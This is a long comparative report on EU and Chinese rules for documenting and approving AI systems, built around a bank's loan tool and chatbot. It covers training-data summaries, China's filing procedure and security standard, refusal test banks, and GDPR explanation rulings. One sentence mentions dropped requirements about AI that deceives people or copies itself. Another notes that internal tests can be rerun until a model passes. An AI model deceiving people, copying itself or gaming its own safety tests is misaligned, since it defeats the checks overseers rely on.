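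Annex XI sets the minimum documentation that providers must keep for regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page lists the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. It also lists the origin of the data, any checks for unsuitable or biased data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe how they evaluated the model, the results, and any testing against deliberate attacks.

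Companies that build on a model get less information about it than regulators do. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the licence, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools for integrating the model, and the type and origin of the training data. It does not list the reasons for design choices or the checks for bias.

Many developers rely on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and separate from the code on marking AI-generated content. Its *Model Documentation Form* combines the two annexes and shows who should receive each item. The last column below adds what the public learns from the training summary.

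| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, EU release date, earlier models it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters (weights) | To two significant figures | A range | A range | No |
| Instructions for integration, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes | No |
| Training steps and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
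| Kinds of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No | A very broad range |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only copyright opt-outs and removal of illegal content |
| Measures against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |

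The form requires little writing. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind design choices. The form has no field for test results, although Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation. The code covers evaluations in its safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Annex XII requires the number of parameters, but under the form, companies building on the model get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

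Developers should give these companies their part of the form without waiting for a request. Regulators have to request information from it, and national authorities have to do so through the AI Office. A request must state its legal basis and can cover only items strictly necessary for the regulator's task.

The code also requires signatories to answer further questions from companies that build on their models. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), copied in AGORA's archive of AI laws, gives signatories 14 days to reply, barring exceptional circumstances. They must also keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

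The bank may need that right to ask questions, because it will have to document whether its loan tool discriminates and the standard package contains nothing about the developer's measures against bias. The developer must supply more only where the bank needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act, and the developer can invoke trade secrets. The two companies could easily disagree about what is necessary, so the bank would be wise to settle this in the licence contract.

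Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from documenting them for regulators and other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. A bank that downloads an open-source model may therefore not receive this documentation. It could test the model freely, but its only information about the training data might be the public summary that open-source developers must still publish.

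### The public summary of training content

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must publish. The summary must cover every stage of training and be available by the time the model reaches the EU market, on the developer's website and wherever else the public can get the model. If the developer later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

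How much the developer must disclose depends on where the data came from. It must name and link to large public datasets. A dataset counts as large if it contains more than 3 percent of the material of one type, such as text or images, across all the public datasets used. For licensed data, the developer need only disclose that licences exist and which types of content they cover, because the rightsholders already know about the licences. It must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known. It must also disclose whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services.

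The developer must give the most detail about scraped websites. It must name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), give the collection period and describe the kinds of site. It must also list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

A newspaper can therefore learn that a developer scraped its site, but not which articles the developer took. A small blog will probably never appear on the list, even if the developer copied every post. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions about unlisted domains.

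The figures on size provide very little information. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold difference. The Commission chose broad ranges to protect trade secrets. A competitor could learn something from the exact mix of data, but a total rounded to one significant figure, which national authorities get, would probably reveal little.

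The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check individual works. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found no real-time monitoring of copyright compliance in training data. Enforcement depends on someone noticing a problem afterwards, and the domain list may be the only way for a rightsholder to do so.

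The summary doesn't have to cover documents that a system looks up while it answers, although the Commission accepts that these can strongly influence the output. If the loan tool reads the bank's lending policy before each recommendation, that policy may affect applicants more than any of the data described in the developer's summary.

### Signatories and everyone else

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance are not on the list.

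Under Article 53(4), providers that have not signed the code of practice must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The article doesn't define "adequate". A developer could presumably fill in the code's documentation form without signing, and would have difficulty justifying a less detailed one. The code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised European standard can create a legal presumption of conformity.

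Every provider must use the Commission's template for the public summary, whether or not it has signed. Enforcement has started for signatories and non-signatories alike. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

### The technical file for a high-risk system

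Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a technical file before the system goes into use. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file has to demonstrate that the system meets the high-risk requirements and let authorities assess this for themselves. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out nine points, which for the loan tool would mean:

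1. A general description, with the tool's purpose, version, hardware, software, interface and instructions.
2. An account of how the bank built it. This includes the licensed model, the design choices and assumptions, any training data and how staff labelled it, human oversight, cybersecurity, and signed and dated test reports that also cover discriminatory effects.
3. Its capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people and the unintended outcomes the bank can foresee.
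4. Why the chosen performance measures suit the tool.
5. The risk management system.
6. Changes the bank has made over the tool's lifetime.
7. The technical standards the bank applied, or what it did instead.
8. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the bank formally declares that the tool meets the requirements.
9. The plan for monitoring performance once the tool is in use.

Accuracy by group and the signed test report are the most useful items to a regulator, but the form for general-purpose models has no equivalent of either. This makes sense, since a bank can measure how well a loan tool does its one job, while a model with thousands of possible uses has no single error rate.

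The second point requires the file to explain "the relevance of the different parameters", which fits language models badly. A bank can explain each parameter in a traditional credit score, such as the number of points an applicant loses for a missed payment, but nobody can explain each of the billions of weights in a language model. The bank will probably describe the inputs instead, such as income and debts, and a regulator would have little choice but to accept that.

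### Training data and annotation in China

China's Interim Measures emphasize using lawful training data more than describing it. Under Article 7, providers that train models must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

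Article 8 covers annotation, which means labelling data, for example by marking a text as illegal or one answer as better than another. Providers must write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, assess the quality of the labels, check samples for accuracy, and train and supervise the annotators. This duty is more specific than anything in Article 53. It is also sensible, because an assistant's behaviour depends directly on which kinds of answers are labelled as better.

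Neither article requires a provider to publish anything. The Interim Measures have no counterpart to the EU's public training summary, so a Chinese newspaper can't use them to find out whether a developer scraped its site. Providers instead disclose information to the state, through inspections and a filing procedure that also sets sampling thresholds for the training corpus.

Article 7 addresses companies that carry out training, so it is not entirely clear how far it applies to a bank that licenses a finished model. The article's reference to foundation models suggests that the bank must at least check that its model has a lawful source. But unlike Annex XII, the Interim Measures don't entitle the bank to documentation from the developer, so it would have to negotiate for that in the contract.

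The table gives sample entries for the loan tool. In this example, bank staff labelled 20,000 old loan files and trained the licensed model further on them, and mainland customers can use the tool through the chatbot. If they couldn't, the Chinese column would be empty.

| Item | Sample entry | EU recipient | Chinese recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's data sources | "Web pages up to March 2026, licensed news archives, no user data" | AI Office and national authorities on request; the bank, in outline | Inspectors, through the bank | EU: yes, in the summary. China: no |
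| Bank's own training data | "20,000 personal loan files, 2019 to 2024" | Financial supervisor | Inspectors | No |
| Annotation rules | "Mark as 'refuse' if repayments exceed 40 percent of net income" | Financial supervisor | Inspectors | No |
| Error rate for a group | "Wrongly recommends refusal for 5 percent of creditworthy applicants under 30" | Financial supervisor | No specific duty | No |

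Further training on this scale would not normally make the bank the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines set a rough threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Above that, the bank would have to publish its own summary, but only of the data it had added.

### How complete the published summaries are

The public summary is the only document that outsiders can assess, and for months almost no summaries were available. In December 2025 the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without a meaningful summary.

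Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January and found four, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They broke the template into 242 checks, gave each answer a full point, half a point or nothing, and weighted the checks by importance. The transparency score combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness score measured how easily readers could find and understand the information. One researcher graded each document and another verified the result.

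| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In Phi-4's document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Microsoft had not labelled the document as its legally required summary, and it has until August 2027 to publish one because Phi-4 came out in December 2024.

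The scores need careful interpretation because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as compulsory, which means a summary can lose points without breaking the law. Bria scored highly partly because it uses only licensed data, which requires little disclosure. More importantly, the researchers had no access to the training data, so a developer could have left a controversial dataset off an otherwise complete form and still scored well.

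Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement, but they were worse. Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which had found 39 summaries by 7 August. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) typically graded them C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires the list. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Some wrote that they "may" filter out illegal content, so it is unclear whether they did.

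The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries by 2 December, of which the lab had graded 64. Fifteen, mostly from small or open-source developers, got a B or better for transparency. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. Twenty-seven of the 64 got a D+ or worse for usefulness. The lab also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but lacked one. This count is preliminary, and a developer may argue that an existing summary covers a related model.

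Chinese developers have also started to publish summaries of their training data. In August the lab had found only MiniMax's, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had published summaries too. People in China can now read about these companies' training data because of an EU law. The summaries' grades are no better than those of the American companies, and DeepSeek's D+ for transparency is among the lowest.

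All of these grades come from one group, which wants more disclosure and wrote its own marking scheme. But anyone can check whether a developer's list of domains is missing. A Swiss public project earned an A, so the large developers can hardly blame a lack of resources for their grades.

### Whether documentation makes decisions transparent

Legislators and advocates often justify documentation as a way to understand what AI systems do. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that companies building on a model need to understand it and its capabilities well. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* argues that transparency has to give people the right information to evaluate a system. By this reasoning, someone who knows the loan tool's purpose, data and error rates can tell where its decisions deserve trust. If the file shows that the bank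 tested the tool only on salaried employees, a self-employed applicant has good reason to doubt a refusal.

A general description of an AI tool doesn't explain why it refused a particular applicant, or why it produced any other output. Training usually starts from random weights, so two models with the same design and data can treat the same applicant differently. Only one of them might rely on the applicant's postcode, yet the descriptions of their design and data could be identical.

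This objection is correct, but documentation still gives an auditor specific claims to test. Suppose that, according to its documentation, the tool wrongly recommends refusal for 5 percent of creditworthy applicants under 30. An auditor runs it on the files of 400 past borrowers of that age who repaid in full. At the documented rate, there should be about 20 wrong refusals, but the auditor counts 38. If that rate were right, a count of at least 38 would occur by chance only about once in 7,000 such tests. The bank now has to explain the gap, whereas without the written figure it could have replied that it expected about 38.

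A document can be checked only if it contains claims precise enough to be wrong. An auditor can test a stated error rate for a named group and version of the tool, and a website's owner can compare a list of scraped domains with the site's visitor logs. A statement such as "may use filters" is too vague to check. Annex IV is therefore much more useful to an auditor than most of the summaries published so far. But even from a perfect Annex IV file, a refused applicant under 30 could learn only how often the tool is wrong about people in that age group, not whether it was wrong in their own case.

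## Filing and security assessment before release in China

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company often has to submit much of its documentation, along with accounts that officials use to test the model themselves. EU regulators usually have to request a developer's documentation.

### Which services have to file

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. The quoted wording comes from a translation of the Chinese central government's text.

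Assessing a technology by its capacity to shape opinion and mobilise people predates generative AI. The CAC's *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定* (2017), a rule on new technology in online news, already used these criteria to grade security assessments. They suit a news app, which can spread a rumour or a call to protest, better than a bank's chatbot, whose answers about mortgage rates are unlikely to mobilise people.

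The Interim Measures don't define either criterion, and the authorities apply them broadly. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's registration system with the British one. It finds that the Chinese system applies in practice to all public-facing AI services in China, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users, even if a foreign company developed them. The bank should therefore assume that Article 17 covers its chatbot.

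### Three procedures

People often use "filing" for three different procedures. One is algorithm filing, which comes from the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. They also cover algorithms that generate, rank or filter content, or make scheduling decisions such as which driver gets a job. The rules let providers file after launch, within ten working days of starting the service. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the CAC then has 30 working days to accept or reject the filing.

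Filing a generative AI service, often called large-model filing, is much more demanding. Officials examine the training data and test the model, and the company needs the CAC's approval before launching the service. Registration is a lighter procedure for an application that directly calls a model already on file, usually through a programming interface.

| | Algorithm filing | Filing of a generative AI service | Registration of an application |
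|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One algorithm in an online service | The service and the model behind it | An application built on a filed model |
| Who handles it | The CAC, through an online system | The provincial office, then the CAC | The local office |
| Assessment | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Full security assessment report, plus official tests | No security assessment report |
| Result | Filing number | Filing number | Launch number |

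Article 17 requires algorithm filing in addition to the security assessment, so a company can need both. The law firm Han Kun (2023) points out that companies supplying the technology behind someone else's service must also file their algorithms. Both the bank and its developer would therefore have to file.

The bank would probably prefer to register the chatbot, but it can do so only if the developer's model is on file in China. Otherwise, the bank would have to file the chatbot and take responsibility for training data it has never seen. The position is less clear if the bank has trained a filed model further on its own data, because officials could well decide that the chatbot no longer "directly calls" the model on file.

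### The steps of a service filing

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city government's guide for companies, sets out six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and receives the filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form and the assessment criteria call for.
3. It assesses the service internally, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
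4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the service passes, the office forwards the case to the CAC. If it fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits.
6. The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to the start.

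The CAC later adds the service to its public list. The guide gives no deadline for either review, so a company can't easily plan a launch date.

The documents include the security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the annotation rules, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company must also supply some test accounts with its content filters on and others with them off. The unfiltered accounts let officials see what the model generates before a filter hides it.

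Pi and colleagues found that the procedure involves repeated consultations with local officials, although no law explicitly provides for these consultations. They could not observe how officials verify the submissions or whether officials have the capacity to do so.

The legal status of filing is also disputed. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that Chinese law should treat algorithm filing as a factual administrative act, which creates no rights or duties by itself. This may suit the online algorithm filing, at least in theory, but it is hard to apply to the filing of a generative AI service, where a refusal keeps the service off the market, as refusing a licence would.

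App stores help enforce these rules. Some have removed apps that did not comply and now ask for an algorithm filing number before listing a new one. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple has added a page for this paperwork to its developer site. Developers of existing apps in mainland China that generate content have until 31 January 2027 to submit it, and developers of new ones must submit it when they apply. Developers that use another company's technology may also have to upload their agreement with it. If the bank's chatbot is part of its iPhone app, the January deadline probably applies.

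### The security standard

Article 17 does not describe the content of a security assessment. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, filled this gap with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described the document as a clear standard for the assessment under Article 17.

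Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued it jointly with the national standards body, and the English translation is SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them.

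| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 400 |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | Ethnicity, region, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
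| Violation of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate answers, answers that don't help the user | 40 |

The minimums come to 1,130 questions, so a provider decides how to distribute at least 870 more. The last group applies only to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information and psychological counselling. The 2025 standard added financial information services to these examples, so a bank's chatbot is more likely to count as one.

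The standard's pass marks are nearly the same as in 2024, but most have a weaker status:

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" | Main text |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix |
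| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix |
| Answers, checked by people | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | Main text; sample size in appendix |
| Answers, checked by software | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | Main text; sample size in appendix |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused | Appendix |
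| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 300 | At most 5% refused | Appendix |

The appendices are "for reference", whereas TC260-003 included all these pass marks in its main text. The difference may not matter much in practice. According to Pi and colleagues, the standard is the de facto benchmark for large-model filing, so a company that ignored the appendices would take a considerable risk.

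The 2025 standard also leaves out some of the requirements in TC260-003. It no longer requires three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house assessment. It no longer tells providers that build on another company's foundation model to use one already on file. It also no longer asks providers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, or to the possible use of AI to create biological weapons.

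### Checks on training data

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, the provider checks a random sample for illegal or "unhealthy" information, which mainly means content with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains such information, the provider must not collect from that source. It samples the data again after collection and must not use the source for training if the sample exceeds the same limit. It must then filter all the data before training.

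Providers must use several sources of training data for each language and each type of data. If they use foreign data, they must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, though the standard gives no figure. All providers must also have evidence of their right to use the data: licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data, collection records for scraped pages and authorisation from users whose inputs they train on. They must not scrape sites that have blocked crawlers.

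For personal information, the English translation of the standard requires both consent and compliance with other legal conditions. The Chinese original, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has "or" between the two, so a provider can train on personal information without consent if a law or administrative regulation gives it another basis.

China's pre-release checks give officials much more access to training data than the EU's public summary of training content gives the public. An assessor can sample 1,000 scraped items and ask where and when each was collected. But the checks mostly test whether the data is lawful and free of prohibited content. A dataset of old loan decisions could pass them all even if loan officers had treated some groups of applicants unfairly.

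### Questions a model must and must not refuse

A provider needs two further question banks, each with at least 500 questions. The first contains questions the model must refuse, such as a request for a text inciting ethnic hatred. It includes at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups.

The other bank contains questions the model must answer. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Without this bank, a developer could pass the refusal test with a model that declined every question about politics. Under the 5 percent limit, the model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 such questions, and its answers must still avoid prohibited content.

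As an exception, the provider of a specialised model can leave subjects the model doesn't deal with out of the questions it must answer, but must then include those subjects among the questions it must refuse. For example, the provider of a banking chatbot can do this with history.

### What a score of 92 percent means

Suppose the developer draws 1,000 questions at random from its main bank, and its staff judge 920 of the answers acceptable, meaning free of all 31 risks. The score is 92 percent, and a 95 percent confidence interval is

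92% ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) = 92% ± 1.7 percentage points

or about 90.3 to 93.7 percent. The whole interval is above the pass mark of 90 percent, so the result is unlikely to be luck. The formula assumes a bank much larger than the sample. With only 2,000 questions in the bank, the interval would be narrower, at about 90.8 to 93.2 percent.

A score closer to the limit would be less convincing. With a large bank, a model whose true rate was 89 percent would still get 900 acceptable answers in about one test out of six. The standard doesn't require the interval to clear the pass mark, and it doesn't stop a company from repeating an internal test until the model passes.

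The interval also applies only to questions like those the provider wrote for the bank, judged by the provider's own criteria for an acceptable answer. Customers may ask quite different questions. There is no separate pass mark for each risk, so in a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 on age discrimination, a model that failed all 50 and passed the rest would still have an overall rate of 97.5 percent.

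The score doesn't show why the model answered as it did. An acceptable answer about older workers counts the same whether training made the model treat age groups alike or certain words in the question triggered a stock reply. The standard also doesn't require any question that asks the model to decide a case, so a model with a perfect score on discrimination could still recommend refusing older loan applicants more often than younger ones with the same finances.

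### What the registers disclose

The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. September and October accounted for 133 of the filings and 224 of the registrations, so most newcomers now build on a model already on file.

The notice lists only one change to an existing filing in those two months. That is surprisingly few, since companies must report such changes within ten working days and developers update their models often. Perhaps most updates don't alter the filed information, or companies fail to report those that do. The standard requires a new security assessment after an important update, but the company organises it itself.

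Applications that are already online must display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page. Customers of the bank in mainland China should therefore be able to find out which company's model answers their questions. Article 50 of the AI Act does not give customers in the EU this right. The CAC's notice is stricter on this point than the security standard, which only recommends disclosing the foundation model. The standard does require providers to tell users about the service's limitations and the personal information it collects, and to summarise its models and algorithms for them.

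The separate register of algorithms has grown quickly. Han Kun (2023) counted 223 entries in January 2023, and Pi and colleagues found 5,822 by November 2025, from 3,787 organisations. Almost 88 percent of these were for generative AI, including those from technical suppliers. Tencent had the most, with 33, while 76 percent of the organisations had only one. Subsidies may have inflated the numbers somewhat, since Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

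Each public entry contains little more than the algorithm's name, category and main purpose, the company, the product and the filing number. The CAC publishes the entries in batches of Word documents, without a search function. The authorities do not publish the self-assessments, annotation rules or test results they receive.

The register is still useful to people who study the industry. For example, DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the release that made the company famous. But a service's entry gives customers almost no help in judging its answers. The complaint isn't only a foreign one, since Liu also criticises the lack of a proper mechanism for public disclosure.

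### Checks before release in the EU

Under the AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model without prior approval. If the model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but still doesn't need clearance from the AI Office to release it.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed before release, but in most cases the provider carries out the assessment. Once the rules apply, the bank will check its loan tool against the Act's requirements, sign the EU declaration of conformity and enter the tool in an EU database. An independent body has to take part only in some cases, such as for certain biometric systems and many medical devices.

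The two sets of rules therefore require checks on different tools. In China, the bank must register or file its chatbot, but Article 17 does not require a filing for the loan tool because only staff use it. In the EU, the bank will have to assess the loan tool, but it can put the chatbot online without prior assessment under the Act. Chinese regulators look first at what an AI system might tell the public, while European regulators look first at how it might affect individuals.

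The Chinese check is stricter in one respect, because officials test the model themselves and can block its release. Under the EU rules, a bank that assesses its own loan tool has an interest in finding that it complies. However, the bank must assess the tool's accuracy and any discriminatory effects for its intended use, and the Chinese filing has no comparable requirement.

### The case for prior filing and the case against

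Filing before release lets a regulator find a dangerous flaw before millions of people use a service. A regulator that relied only on inspection after release would first have to discover the service and its faults. Filing also gives the regulator leverage, since a company eager to launch will answer questions that it might resist for months afterwards. The procedure makes companies write annotation rules and keep records of their data. The Hangzhou court also counted a completed filing as evidence of care.

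Filing can also help regulators learn. Jia, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, calls TC260-003 the first text from a national body in China to set substantive requirements for assessing AI algorithms. Jia argues that regulators can gain experience and improve the rules only once they have such a starting point. A Jia Kai is listed among the drafters of TC260-003, so the author may not be an outsider, but later events support the argument. The authorities have since added labelling to the filing procedure, and the latest batch of filings includes a service that imitates human interaction.

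The main criticism of filing is that it checks control of content more than the quality of answers or decisions. The standard's minimum question counts support this criticism. At least 850 of the 2,000 test questions must concern prohibited or discriminatory content, but as few as 40 need to concern inaccurate and unhelpful answers. A model could get all 40 wrong and still score 98 percent overall. The standard's main text requires measures to improve accuracy, but the assessor only checks that the technical plan includes some.

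Algorithm filing has the same gap. Pi and colleagues compared the self-assessment templates for seven types of algorithm and found that only the one for scheduling and decision-making algorithms requires an evaluation of decisions. The two templates for generative AI do not, although companies increasingly use language models to recommend decisions about people.

Article 17 was arguably never meant to regulate lending, and other laws deal with automated decisions. A filing number therefore shows only that officials accepted the service after a review whose rigour outsiders can't judge. If the chatbot started telling customers whether they qualified for a loan, the same number would appear beside those assessments, although the filing procedure doesn't require testing whether they are correct or fair.

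## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Notices, technical files and filings describe an AI system in general, but an applicant whom a bank turns down wants to know why, and what would have changed the decision. EU and Chinese law both give people some right to an explanation. The oldest of these rights come from data-protection law, not from the AI Act or the Interim Measures, and each applies under different conditions.

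### Two articles of the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the applicant in the example is the data subject, the person whose data an organisation uses. The bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

Article 22(1) gives data subjects a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the controller relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

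Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and learn the significance and likely consequences for them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this included the reasons for an individual decision, because the word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding preamble. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question in 2025. It had already ruled in 2023 that a company that only calculates a score can count as making the decision.

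### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a consumer a loan, the consumer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The dispute reached the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the CJEU, where it became *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

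If SCHUFA had been right that only the lender made a decision, nobody would have had to give the consumer an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Only the first condition was in real doubt. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and so refuse almost every applicant with a poor one. On those facts, calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, points out that the judgment also treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

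Article 22 could apply to the bank even though its loan officers sign every decision. SCHUFA dealt with a score that one company passes to another, so it doesn't directly govern a tool that a bank uses in-house, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily. If the officers refuse nearly everyone the tool recommends refusing, their signatures change no more than the German lenders' did. The data-protection authorities' guidelines also disregard token human involvement.

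The officers may agree with 97 percent of recommendations because the tool is good, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they are rubber-stamping. A regulator would learn more from how long they spend on each file, whether they read the applicant's documents or only the tool's summary, and what happened in the other 3 percent of cases.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

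In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the logic involved. The credit agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019.

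By then, the agency had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it gave her indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand. The agency disclosed nothing more after losing, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, considered what it had already disclosed sufficient. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

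An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the agency disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have had to list scores from the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. The article requires "meaningful" information, which the Dutch version renders as useful and the Romanian as relevant, and the court held that these senses complement each other. It also noted that the GDPR requires information for data subjects to be concise and intelligible. Its most important argument was that the right exists to help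 people contest decisions, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons for them.

Under the judgment, a controller must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the controller from explaining it. For profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data.

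The words "actually applied" may prove the hardest part of the judgment to comply with. Even a clear explanation breaches the GDPR if the system used a different basis for the decision. However, the judges didn't adopt the expert's list of comparison scores, so applicants have few ways to check an explanation themselves. They can see whether the bank has their income right, but they usually have to trust its account of how their income affected the decision, unless an authority or court investigates.

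### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, and it applies even if a person makes the final decision. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official text as amended, the right has these elements:

- **Holder:** anyone subject to a decision that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output.
- **Systems:** the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, but not critical infrastructure.
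- **Effect:** the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
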